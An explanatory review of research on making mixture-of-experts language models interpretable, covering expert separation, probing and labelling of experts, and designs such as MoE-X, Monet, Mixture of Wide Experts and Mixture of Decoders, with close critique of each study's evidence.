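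Wang, Bhagia and Min say that this separation doesn't reduce general performance, which is nearly right. The complete EMO model scored 0.4 points higher than the standard one on MMLU but 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four sets of tests. The average for the subsets leaves out MMLU's "other" category, a mixture of subjects that fit nowhere else. In the shorter run, EMO's subsets did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch. The researchers explain that the category isn't a single domain, and they take the poor result as evidence that EMO keeps different abilities in different experts.

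An earlier paper, *ModuleFormer* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also proposed a language model in which modularity would emerge from a mixture of experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce the model and found that it did no better than standard mixtures and deteriorated badly with less than 40% of the experts. They also tried converting a standard model by applying the document pools only during a final 50 billion tokens of training. Keeping only 32 experts then lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for a model that had used pools throughout. Experts can therefore be separated to some extent after the main training, but less than when the pools are used from the start.

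EMO's result has two limits for explanation and verification. First, a separate part can still be very large. Going by the published totals, a version with 16 experts in each layer has nearly two billion parameters, far more than anyone can explain neuron by neuron. Second, findings about that version may not hold for the complete model, because the complete model's router may send some mathematical tokens to experts outside the subset.

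Wang, Bhagia and Min also took out a subset of 32 experts, trained it further and put it back. The complete model improved, but it didn't perform as well as the subset did alone.

### Training experts apart

*FlexOlmo* (2025) presents another approach, which involves no joint training at any stage and lets organisations contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each organisation trains an expert on its own data, and a domain-based router then joins these experts to a general expert trained on public text. Users can later leave out an expert, along with the influence of its data, without retraining the rest.

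The researchers tested this with public text and seven specialised collections that stood in for private data. Adding the independent experts to the general one improved results by a relative 41% on average. The combined model also beat a standard mixture trained with the same amount of computation and unrestricted access to all the data.

This gives a clearer kind of separation than routing statistics can. If only one expert has trained on a hospital's records, developers know which expert to examine for what the model learned from them. Wang, Bhagia and Min object that fixing domains in advance restricts what the model can learn and makes it harder to apply to new domains. *FlexOlmo*'s comparison with the standard mixture is some evidence that performance need not drop much. Independent training still doesn't ensure that each expert does only one job, since an expert trained on medical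 records also learns grammar, dates and arithmetic from them.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has applied the idea to post-training, the stage that gives a model particular skills after its initial training on text. Ai2's *Train separately, merge together* describes training domain experts independently and merging them into one mixture, where developers can then upgrade one expert without affecting the others. If that holds in general, people who explain or verify the experts would not have to repeat their work on every expert after each upgrade.

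### Cutting the connections between parts

EMO and *FlexOlmo* encourage separation through the data each expert receives. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, worked directly on the connections inside ordinary layers. Their networks have no router, so they are not mixtures of experts, but they show the effect of separation alone.

The researchers divide a layer's inputs and outputs into clusters. Clusterability is the sum of the squared weights inside clusters, divided by the sum of all the squared weights:

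$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{inside}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} W_{ij}^2}.$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from input $i$ to output $j$. If two connections of strength 3 lie inside clusters and two of strength 1 run between them, $C$ is 18/20, or 0.9. A value of 1 means no connection runs between clusters. With two clusters of equal size, a random network scores about 0.5.

Ordinary training produced little separation. A network that classified small photographs into ten classes had a clusterability of only about 0.6, even after an algorithm had looked for the best two clusters. Golechha and colleagues then changed the training objective to penalise connections between clusters as well as errors. This was very effective at cutting connections. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, two passes of further training raised clusterability with four clusters from 0.24 to 0.97.

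The penalty did not make the clusters specialise. The researchers turned off one cluster at a time to see whether it was necessary, and then all the clusters but one to see whether that one was sufficient. In the photograph classifier, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in a network trained without the penalty also specialised in particular classes. In a version of Google's Gemma model trained on chemistry questions, the clusters did not correspond to types of chemistry problem with or without the penalty, and the version with the penalty performed worse. The results for GPT-2 are hard to interpret, because the main text and an appendix contradict each other on whether clusters work better alone in the modular model or in the ordinary one.

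Golechha and colleagues conclude that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected", but they did find that the clustered network had smaller circuits. A circuit is the part of a network left after a program deletes every connection that a given behaviour doesn't need. For the photograph classifier, circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. The penalty applied to only 1,024 connections, or 0.37% of the network's parameters, so deleting those connections can't account for the difference. Training must have rearranged the computation into a more compact form, which gives people less to explain for each class. The researchers measured this only on small image networks, because deleting connections one by one takes too much computation for larger models.

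## Explaining the experts of an existing language model

An expert that can't handle a domain alone might still have a describable role in the complete model. Herbst and colleagues looked for such roles in mixtures of experts that weren't trained to be interpretable. They compared the neurons in experts with those in dense models, which aren't divided into experts. They also labelled whole experts and checked some of the labels against the words that the experts made more likely. They concluded that mixtures are "inherently interpretable at the expert level". A later test of the same labelling method on ordinary text gave much lower scores.

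### Probing a few neurons at a time

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a network's activations. In k-sparse probing, the classifier can use only k neurons. Information about digits, for example, is concentrated if the probe can detect them with one neuron and spread out if it needs 64.

To choose the neurons for a concept, Herbst and colleagues calculated for each neuron $j$

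$$a_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid y=0]\,\right|,$$

where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average, and $y$ is 1 for tokens that have the concept and 0 for the rest. A neuron that averages 3.1 on digits and 0.2 on other tokens gets 2.9, so it ranks above one that averages 1.0 and 0.6. The probe uses the k neurons with the largest differences.

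The study covered 58 concepts and 12 models, six of them mixtures and six dense. Sixteen concepts were parts of speech, 12 came from LaTeX, 20 came from computer code, and 10 were properties of the text itself, such as starting with a capital letter. For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They trained probes on three quarters of the tokens, with k doubling from 1 to 64, and tested them on the rest.

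They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged tokens that really have the concept) and recall $R$ (the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Herbst and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of a dense model, and on every expert in every layer of a mixture. For each model, they reported the score of the best probe for each concept and each k, where a perfect score is 1.

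The mixtures had their largest advantage at k = 1. A single neuron in the best expert often did nearly as well as 64, while single neurons in the dense models did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token, beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all seven billion. Sparser routing also seemed to help. Mixtral, which activates two of its eight experts, did better than comparable dense models but worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates eight of 128, or about 6%.

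### How fair the comparison is

Herbst and colleagues mostly compare models with a similar number of active parameters, and the two OLMo models also have a similar total number of parameters. So the advantage of mixtures is unlikely to come just from having more parameters.

The comparison doesn't control for the number of candidate probes. The best probe for OLMo-7B is chosen from 32, one for each layer, while the best is chosen from 1,024 for OLMoE, 256 for Mixtral, and 6,144 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The best of a larger set tends to score higher even if the typical expert is no more readable than a dense layer. This could also explain part of the difference between Mixtral and Qwen3, though the two models differ in other ways, such as expert size (14,336 neurons in Mixtral and 768 in Qwen3).

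The scores of individual experts are also noisier, because Herbst and colleagues kept only the tokens that the router had sent to each expert. If Qwen3's router spread 5,000 tokens evenly, each expert would receive about 310, leaving about 78 for the test. A probe whose true accuracy is 80% would typically score four or five percentage points too high or too low on 78 tokens, compared with about one point on the 1,250 test tokens for a dense layer. Luck will usually inflate the best of several thousand such noisy scores. Scoring the best probe again on fresh tokens would remove this bias, but the paper describes only training and test tokens.

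Keeping only the tokens routed to an expert can make the probe's task easier. Suppose that 90% of those tokens are LaTeX superscripts. A probe that labels every token a superscript then gets an F1 score of 0.95 without using the neurons. Herbst and colleagues describe balancing the tokens before applying this filter rather than after. They acknowledge that the router has already sorted the tokens coarsely, and they use the filter because they want to know what an expert represents when it runs. That is a reasonable question, but a fair comparison would test the dense model on the same filtered tokens.

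These problems don't explain away the result at k = 1, but that result is what we would expect if they mattered. Extra candidates and easier tokens have more room to raise a probe's score with one neuron than with 64, where most probes may already be close to the maximum.

The choice of concepts also limits the finding. Regular expressions, which are fixed patterns of characters, define 42 of the 58 concepts, and the other 16 are parts of speech. The mixtures did better in all four categories, but none contains anything like irony, a legal argument or an intention to deceive. Concepts that a short search pattern can find are probably among the easiest for a single neuron to represent.

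A probe's success also doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic. A good probe with k = 1 shows that one neuron is enough to detect the concept, but that neuron may respond to other things too. A neuron that responds to both superscripts and Turkish surnames will still detect superscripts almost perfectly, because so few of the 2,500 tokens without superscripts are Turkish surnames. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic, and they expect some superposition to remain.

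### What small networks add

Chaudhari and colleagues found less superposition in their small artificial networks when the networks had more experts. One reason is that concepts in different experts can't interfere with each other, whereas in an undivided network any two concepts can.

Less superposition overall didn't give every expert a clear role, though. One experiment used 100 small mixtures, each with ten experts, trained on 100 artificial concepts. With ordinary random starting values, 461 of the 1,000 experts didn't represent any concept cleanly, and 387 represented only one cleanly. Assigning concepts to experts at the start reduced the number with no cleanly represented concept to 335. The experts kept only the more important concepts separate, and when all concepts were equally important, the experts stored them all in superposition.

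Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a mixture that could match a simple dense network without using superposition. It has a separate expert for every combination of concepts that can occur together. If ten of 100 concepts occur at a time, it would need about 17 trillion experts. In real mixtures, each expert has to handle many combinations, so they can't get rid of superposition this way.

These networks had no attention heads and didn't predict text, and their concepts were independent of one another. Many of the experiments used one active expert and no load balancing. Chaudhari and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the findings apply to real mixtures. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) raises the same doubt about specialisation in general. Experts divide up well-defined clusters in synthetic data, but it is unclear whether they do so with real language.

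### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues next tried to describe each expert as a unit. They took snippets of 32 tokens from different documents, about two million tokens in all, and scored each snippet $s$ for expert $i$ by

$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2 .$$

This is the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector, taken at the token where the product is largest. It measures how much the expert changes the transformer's running total.

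For each expert, Herbst and colleagues kept the 40 snippets with the highest scores. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 20 of these snippets and the three tokens the expert promoted most when it was most active, and the model wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. They found the tokens with the logit lens, which applies the transformer's final step (turning a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary) directly to the expert's output. The same language model then judged whether the label fitted ten of the remaining snippets and ten others on which different experts in the same layer were active.

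They labelled the experts in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, nearly 1,100 experts in total. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and the scores for Qwen3 were often above 0.9.

Some labels failed because they were too narrow. One OLMoE expert ran on verbs after words such as "to" and "will". Several of the 20 snippets happened to contain verbs like "defeat" and "dominate", so the language model wrote a label about achievement and overcoming. When it applied this label to new snippets, it accepted only one of the ten it should have accepted and wrongly accepted none, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 score of 0.18. For another expert, "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 snippets and the label described abbreviations, but the expert also helped to complete ordinary words such as "jungle".

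Other labels are too vague to distinguish one expert from another. The labels for experts 7 and 8 in an early layer of OLMoE both begin "Mid-word tokens within proper nouns" and continue with technical vocabulary. A reader could not predict from these labels which of the two experts the router will choose for a new surname.

The scores also cover very little of what an expert does. Two million tokens make 62,500 snippets, and Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested each label using only the 40 where the expert had the strongest effect. An OLMoE expert runs on one token in eight on average. Its label therefore describes what it does in the rare cases where its effect is strongest, and the score shows that the description fits other such cases.

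### A test on ordinary text

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether a description of an expert predicts when the router will select it. They repeated the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues on OLMoE and on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each expert, they used 15 snippets with at least one token routed to it, however small the effect, and 85 in which the router never selected it. The language model that applied the labels also had stricter instructions, and rejected matches based only on a shared word.

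| Source of the prediction | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels made with the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| *RouterInterp* | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On OLMoE, the labels did slightly worse than a plain list of tokens, and 19% of the experts scored exactly zero because their labels were too narrow.

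Lasy and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with the earlier ones. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 score of 0.67 when half the snippets are positive, but only 0.26 when 15% are. A label that accepts 80% of the positive snippets and 20% of the negative ones scores 0.80 with ten of each, but about 0.55 with 15 positive and 85 negative. A label can therefore score lower on the new test without being less accurate. The scores of 0.38 and 0.31 are lower still, so the change in proportions probably isn't the only reason. Including weak activations and judging more strictly may account for the rest.

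Lasy and colleagues' own method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that people can name. For each expert, they found the 45 features that most affected whether the router selected it. A language model then read examples containing each feature, some where the router chose the expert and some where it didn't, and wrote one description covering all 45 features.

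This worked better, but only about 47% of the gpt-oss-20b snippets selected using the descriptions used the expert. The descriptions also get longer as they cover more features. The method requires training a sparse autoencoder for every layer, which takes a lot of compute. Herbst and colleagues had hoped to avoid this training by labelling whole experts.

The two sets of results are compatible. An expert might run on all kinds of text but have a strong effect only inside LaTeX formulas. The label "LaTeX" would then fit the snippets where the expert's effect is strongest but be bad at predicting when the router selects the expert. A label that fits only those snippets does little to explain the expert.

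### Checking the labels against the model's output

A transformer turns its final running total into scores for the next token. Because the total is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each expert added to the score of a particular token. This method is called direct logit attribution:

$$A_{v \to t} = \mathrm{LN}(v)^{\top} w_t .$$

Here $v$ is the expert's weighted output, $w_t$ is a fixed vector for token $t$, and LN is a linear approximation of the rescaling the model applies before its final step. A large positive result means the expert directly made the token more likely.

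Herbst and colleagues applied this to 30 OLMoE experts, ten chosen at random from each of three layers. For each expert, Gemini wrote 20 short texts using only the label. Each text had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In a sentence about addressing "the elephant in the room", the trigger was "the" and the target was "room". In most cases, the labelled expert's contribution to the target ranked first in its layer, or at least in the top eight. In 80% of cases, the router did not select the expert on texts written for other experts.

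These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. OLMoE activates eight of the 64 experts in a layer, and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any selected expert that makes the target even slightly more likely is in the top eight. A router that chose at random would leave out a given expert 87.5% of the time, so the 80% figure for unrelated texts doesn't show selectivity. However, the router consistently selected the experts on texts written for their own labels, and this contrast shows that the labels contain real information about when these experts run.

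The test provides less evidence about what the model depends on. Direct attribution leaves out an expert's effects through later layers, and one of the three layers studied had 11 others after it. The researchers also measured contributions in an unaltered model and did not remove any experts to see which predictions got worse.

### Domains, tokens or tasks

Researchers have long disagreed about whether each expert handles a subject, such as biology, or responds to particular words or grammatical markers, whatever the subject. Lasy and colleagues quote the developers of Mixtral, who were surprised to find no obvious pattern by topic.

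Herbst and colleagues propose that an expert performs a narrow task, which may or may not belong to one domain. In OLMoE, an expert in an early layer completes chemical names after endings such as "amine", and one in a late layer supplies the vocabulary of role-playing games. An expert in ERNIE suggests likely continuations after "and" or "or".

They also measured specialisation without using labels. They divided the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of related tokens and compared each expert's mix of groups with the average for its layer. A score of 0 means the mixes are the same, and 1 means they have nothing in common. They calculated one score for the tokens an expert receives and another for the tokens it promotes. The table gives the scores for three OLMoE experts.

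| Expert's label, shortened | Received, 10 groups | Received, 5,000 groups | Promoted, 10 groups | Promoted, 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes LaTeX brackets | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Role-playing game terms | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Asian and African names | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The LaTeX and gaming experts receive a fairly ordinary mix of tokens but promote a narrow range. The expert for names does the reverse. This is good evidence that the tokens an expert receives may reveal little about its role.

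In late layers, scores for promoted tokens are much higher with 5,000 groups than with 10, which Herbst and colleagues take as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. But finer groups tend to raise the score of any specialised expert, because merging groups can hide differences but can't create them. The 10 broad groups also don't correspond to subjects, and one consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth". So an expert devoted to biology might well score low with 10 groups and high with 5,000.

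Lasy and colleagues argue that most experts don't have a single speciality. They took the 20 features that best predicted the selection of each expert and sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. The features of an expert with a single theme would fall into one group, while 20 features chosen at random would cover about 17. Experts averaged 11.3 groups in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. One expert's description covered both instructions in the C programming language and herbs and spices. With about 50 groups, a broad subject such as medicine could easily span several, so expecting only one is rather strict. Even so, a 12-word label has little room to describe 11 groups.

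They suggest that one expert can handle both C instructions and recipes for the same reason that neurons show superposition, which is that the two rarely appear together and so interfere little. This also fits the results of Chaudhari and colleagues, because an expert can store its concepts separately even when the router sends it unrelated kinds of text.

Zhou and colleagues looked for specialisation among neurons and found some support for both older views. In six mixtures of experts, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most in a given domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. Between 13% and 23% of experts held most of the domain-specific neurons, and the router favoured those experts for that domain. The same experts also processed text from other domains, so labelling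 them by domain would describe only a tendency.

The strength of such tendencies varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing on Hebrew and English text, and found that 56% of experts in a Qwen model and about a quarter in a Nemotron model had a measurable preference for one of the languages. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) accepts that experts must specialise for a mixture to use its parameters well, but argues that we shouldn't expect the divisions to match human categories unless developers explicitly train for that.

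### From a label to an account of the computation

The expert that closes LaTeX brackets is one of the clearest successes. Its label fitted all ten positive snippets and none of the ten negative ones. The expert is in the last layer of OLMoE, so its output goes straight into the prediction. The label describes what this output tends to achieve, but gives almost no information about how the expert produces it.

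The expert has 1,024 neurons and about 6.3 million parameters. It computes its activations as

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x .$$

Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the incoming vector $x$, passes one through Swish (a smooth version of an on-off switch), and multiplies the result by the other. To explain the computation, we would need to know which directions in $x$ indicate an open bracket, which neurons respond to them, and how those neurons' outputs favour one closing bracket over two.

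We would also have to look outside the expert, because it processes one token at a time and can't count the open brackets in earlier tokens. Attention heads must have brought that information forward, perhaps with the help of experts in earlier layers. The last expert may only make a closing bracket more likely when it receives a signal that a bracket is still open. "Closes brackets" therefore describes something that several parts of the model do together.

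The label also doesn't describe what the expert does with most of its inputs, because the router sends it a nearly ordinary mix of tokens, most of which are outside formulas. Even within formulas, we can't use the label to predict what will happen when the nesting is unusually deep or there is a deliberate error.

In a plain-language summary for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Herbst and colleagues say that the trend towards fewer active experts is making AI "more transparent by design". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that sparser routing may make it easier to find which part of a model is involved in a particular operation. In the paper itself they are more careful, and recommend treating labels as tentative summaries, testing them by removing experts and using unfamiliar text, and not relying on interpretability alone to guarantee safety.

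## Building experts that people can read

Labels for the experts in ordinary language models are tentative, partly because nobody trained those experts to be easy to describe. Researchers can instead design experts to be readable. They can make fewer neurons respond to each token, use far more and smaller experts, give each expert its own place to write its output, or build the experts out of simple models such as decision trees. Each choice lowers accuracy, requires more computation or limits the tasks that the model can handle.

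The main alternative is to train a sparse autoencoder on a finished model and read the autoencoder's features. The autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly, so the model predicts less well when it runs on the reconstructions.

### Few active neurons for each token

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, the paper that describes MoE-X, begins with small transformers trained one character at a time on written records of chess games. In chess, unlike ordinary text, we know what the network should represent, namely which piece is on which square. The 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece give 768 possible facts, such as "there is a white knight on f3".

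The researchers measured readability in two ways. For coverage, they found the neuron that best detects each fact and averaged the F1 scores across facts. For reconstruction, they used only neurons whose signal for a fact is correct at least 95% of the time, and measured how well the whole board can be recovered from these neurons together.

Wider layers raised coverage, and sparser activations usually did too, although the sparsest setting wasn't always best. A model with very wide layers reached 0.53, while a narrower model and its attached sparse autoencoder, with about the same total number of parameters, reached 0.45.

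A mixture of experts is already a wide layer with few active neurons. To see this, put the neurons of all $n$ experts side by side and multiply each activation by the router's weight for its expert:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_j\,(g_j z_j) = W z .$$

Here $z_j$ holds the activations of expert $j$, $g_j$ is its weight, and $W_j$ turns its activations into an output. $W$ and $z$ are the corresponding quantities for all the experts joined together. Experts that the router leaves out contribute only zeros to $z$, but nearly all the neurons in a selected expert may still be active.

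MoE-X therefore changes the experts first. GPT-2's activation function leaves almost every neuron at least slightly active. MoE-X uses ReLU, which sets every negative input to exactly zero. The chess model runs two experts on every token, with 2,048 neurons in each. On average, about 166 of these 4,096 neurons were active, compared with about 4,091 when the researchers restored GPT-2's function.

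It then changes the router, which selects the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. Counting them exactly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number from the token's vector and some summary statistics of each expert's parameters:

$$\text{active neurons} \approx D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

$D$ is the number of neurons in the expert, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the estimated mean and spread of the inputs to those neurons, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio $\mu/\sigma$ of −1 predicts about 325 active neurons and a ratio of −2 predicts about 47, so the router ranks an expert with the lower ratio higher.

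The table compares models with the same number of active parameters on chess.

| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Nearly all the improvement in coverage comes from using a mixture. Some of it may come from choosing the best neurons from a larger pool, 16,384 compared with 4,096 in the dense model. The changes specific to MoE-X mainly improve reconstruction, and most of that gain comes from ReLU. An ordinary mixture with only ReLU added scored 0.829 on reconstruction.

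The result also depends on building the experts of MoE-X from the parameters of a trained dense model. When the researchers trained MoE-X from scratch, its reconstruction score was only 0.657, slightly worse than the 0.674 of a dense model they had trained for longer. They point out that with two of eight experts active, each expert is trained on only about a quarter of the data.

They then trained two versions on web text, with 180 million and 555 million active parameters. On one standard collection, the smaller version had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 18.4 for an ordinary mixture and 22.8 for GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters. GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder scored 31.6. The larger MoE-X scored 14.8, slightly better than the 15.4 of an ordinary mixture of its size, so the design seems to worsen predictions only slightly, if at all.

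The readability test on text had a language model describe 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and then use the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate each one. Random selection removed the advantage of having more neurons to choose from, and the passages included weak activations as well as strong ones. The smaller MoE-X scored about the same as the sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small, and the larger one scored higher. The second comparison favors MoE-X because the autoencoder was attached to a much smaller model. The published examples include neurons that respond to times of day, ordinal numbers and currency symbols. Such features are useful to identify, but they are much simpler than a plan or an intention.

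### A quarter of a million experts in each layer

Lasy and colleagues point out that text contains far more narrow topics than an ordinary layer has experts, so some experts have to handle several topics. One response is to add experts, and *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) raises the number to 262,144 in every layer.

Storing that many experts separately takes too much memory. Park and colleagues calculate that an earlier design would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer for a million experts, even with one neuron in each. Monet stores halves of experts and combines them as needed. In one version, a bottom half reads the incoming vector and a top half writes the output:

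$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j .$$

$U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to bottom half $i$, $V_j$ and $c_j$ belong to top half $j$, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. With 512 of each half, the layer can form 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts while storing only 1,024 halves. Doubling the number of halves would quadruple the number of experts. Another version splits each expert's neurons evenly between its two halves, and it scored better on the language tests.

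Because of this arrangement, the experts share parameters. In the version with bottom and top halves, 512 experts share each bottom half, so their neurons respond identically to every token and only their outputs differ. Editing one expert's parameters also changes more than a thousand other experts.

Park and colleagues trained Monet at three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, alongside dense models with the Llama design. The table gives the average scores on eight language tests for the better version of Monet.

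| Dense model | Score | Monet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 46.3% | 850 million | 45.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 48.4% | 1.4 billion | 47.8% |
| 3.8 billion | 52.0% | 4.1 billion | 51.1% |

Monet does slightly worse at every size, although it has slightly more parameters. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 0.7 points at the smallest size and 1.7 at the largest, so there is no sign that it closes as the models grow.

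Park and colleagues compare this with Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose average fell from 57.1% to 47.3% when it ran on the output of sparse autoencoders in its feed-forward layers. This is a large drop, but it only matters if people want to run the model through the autoencoders, for example to edit its behaviour, since they can study the model without changing it.

The evidence that Monet's experts are readable consists mostly of examples. One expert responds to the names of US states and another to chemical formulas. Park and colleagues also contrast an expert that responds to "Bay" as a place with one that responds to it in "Bayesian". But in seven of the ten examples they print for the geographical expert, the active token is "Water", in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". Their label, "Bay Areas", fits only the other three. They acknowledge that they have not measured the quality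 of such descriptions.

The Monet paper tested the effect of removing experts. It assigned an expert to a subject if the expert's routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other subject. By this standard, OLMoE had no specialised experts. Removing Monet's chemistry experts lowered its chemistry score by 5.5 percentage points, while removing its law experts lowered its law score by only 0.8. These figures are hard to interpret because Monet's 1.4-billion-parameter version scores about 35% on MMLU, only about 10 points above guessing, so it has little knowledge to lose.

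A version trained on code gave clearer results. Removing its Python experts lowered the success rate by 30.6 percentage points on Python problems and by an average of 1.1 points on five other languages. Removing them therefore hurt performance much more on Python than on the other languages, though this doesn't show what the experts do.

Monet did badly when the MoE-X researchers tested it on chess. Its two versions had coverage of 0.31 and 0.28, both lower than the dense model's. The researchers suspect that combining halves prevents the experts from working independently. Their test scored individual neurons, weighted by the router, whereas Park and colleagues make claims about whole experts. So the chess result doesn't refute those claims, but it shows that a model can look readable on one measure and unreadable on another.

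### A separate place for each expert to write

An ordinary mixture adds its experts' outputs together in the same vector, even if the experts handle different concepts. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) keeps the outputs separate by having each expert read the whole incoming vector but write only to its own fixed entries in the output.

Their language models have 768 experts per layer and vectors with 768 entries, so each expert corresponds to exactly one entry. Each expert has eight neurons and returns a single number. The router selects 38 experts for each token, and the layer leaves the other 730 entries unchanged.

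Mankash and colleagues trained this design, a dense model, and an ordinary mixture of experts on 10 billion tokens each, with roughly equal computation per token. They then had a language model describe each output entry based on passages where the entry's value was high, and test the description on new passages. The score rises when an entry's own description fits it better than a description of another entry does.

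| Model | Total parameters | Prediction loss | Readability | Readability with a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 104 million | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 274 million | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Ordinary mixture | 364 million | 2.22 | 0.268 | not reported |

The new design is slightly more readable than a dense model with a sparse autoencoder, and it predicts text slightly better than the dense model. But it predicts text much worse than an ordinary mixture, with a loss of 2.417 compared with 2.22, or a perplexity of about 11.2 compared with 9.2. Some of this gap may be due to the ordinary mixture's extra parameters and its 3.3% more computation per token.

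The ordinary mixture's low readability score doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues' findings about the neurons inside experts, because Mankash and colleagues examined the entries of the layer's output, where nothing makes an ordinary mixture keep concepts separate.

The researchers also used the entries to change the model's behaviour. When a detector that read 15 of them flagged a request as hazardous, the researchers added a stored pattern to seven entries to steer the next token towards a refusal. The model then began to refuse 99 of 100 hazardous requests, but also nine of 100 harmless ones. The same procedure made the dense model refuse only two hazardous requests. This is evidence that the entries can be used to influence the output, although it concerns only the next token and one kind of intervention.

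The separation holds only within a layer. Attention and later layers can still combine the entries into concepts spread over many of them.

### Splitting a layer of a finished model

Developers who already have a good dense model may not want to train another. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes the Mixture of Decoders, which replaces a feed-forward layer of an existing model with a mixture that imitates that layer.

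In a feed-forward layer, an encoder computes the neurons' activations $z$, and a decoder turns them into the output. The new layer keeps an ordinary encoder, with as many neurons as the original, but has tens of thousands of decoders. A router selects a few decoders for each token (32 in the main readability tests).

GPT-2 small shows why the decoders can't be stored in full. Each would have 3,072 × 768 parameters, so the 21,490 that Oldfield and colleagues use would need about 51 billion. They avoid this by giving all the decoders one shared matrix $D$ and letting each decoder rescale its output. The whole layer then computes

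$$y = (C^{\top}a) * (D^{\top}z),$$

where $a$ holds the router's weights, each row of $C$ holds one decoder's scaling factors, and $*$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose the shared matrix gives an output of (10, 4). One decoder scales the entries by 1 and 0.5, giving (10, 2), and another scales them by 0 and 2, giving (0, 8). If both have a weight of 0.5, the layer outputs (5, 5). For GPT-2 small, the shared matrix and all the scaling factors take about 19 million parameters.

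Oldfield and colleagues trained Mixture of Decoders layers to reproduce the output of the original layers in four models, from GPT-2 small to a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared these layers with transcoders, replacement layers that have many neurons but activate only a few at a time. With the same number of parameters, the Mixture of Decoders preserved the models' predictions better regardless of how many units were active, and its error in reproducing a layer was up to ten times smaller.

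It was about as readable as the alternatives. On 34 tasks that tested for known concepts, such as the topic of a news article, the best single decoder did about as well as the best neuron in a transcoder. The researchers also strengthened 100 decoders one at a time while the model continued the phrase "Let's talk about". Two language models rated how much the continuations shared a theme and how fluent they were, and gave the designs similar ratings. The advantage is therefore that the layer loses less accuracy than the alternatives while being about as readable.

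The detection tests also concern the router's weights, which show when a decoder runs. The decoder then rescales a mixture of thousands of neurons, which may all be active and polysemantic. A good label for a decoder may therefore describe very little of its computation.

### Whether readability survives scale

The largest models in these studies have about four billion parameters, a hundredth of the 400 billion in Trinity-Large-Thinking. Oldfield and colleagues expect their method to work on models with tens of billions of parameters but lacked the computing resources to check. At the sizes tested, the larger MoE-X was more readable than the smaller one, but Monet's performance loss did not shrink with size.

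*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a related design, transformers in which training sets most of the connections to zero. The circuits behind simple behaviours were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss, and larger models offered a better trade-off between ability and readability. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that such models are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters and take much more computation than usual to train. The size limit may not apply to mixtures of experts, because weight-sparse transformers have no router.

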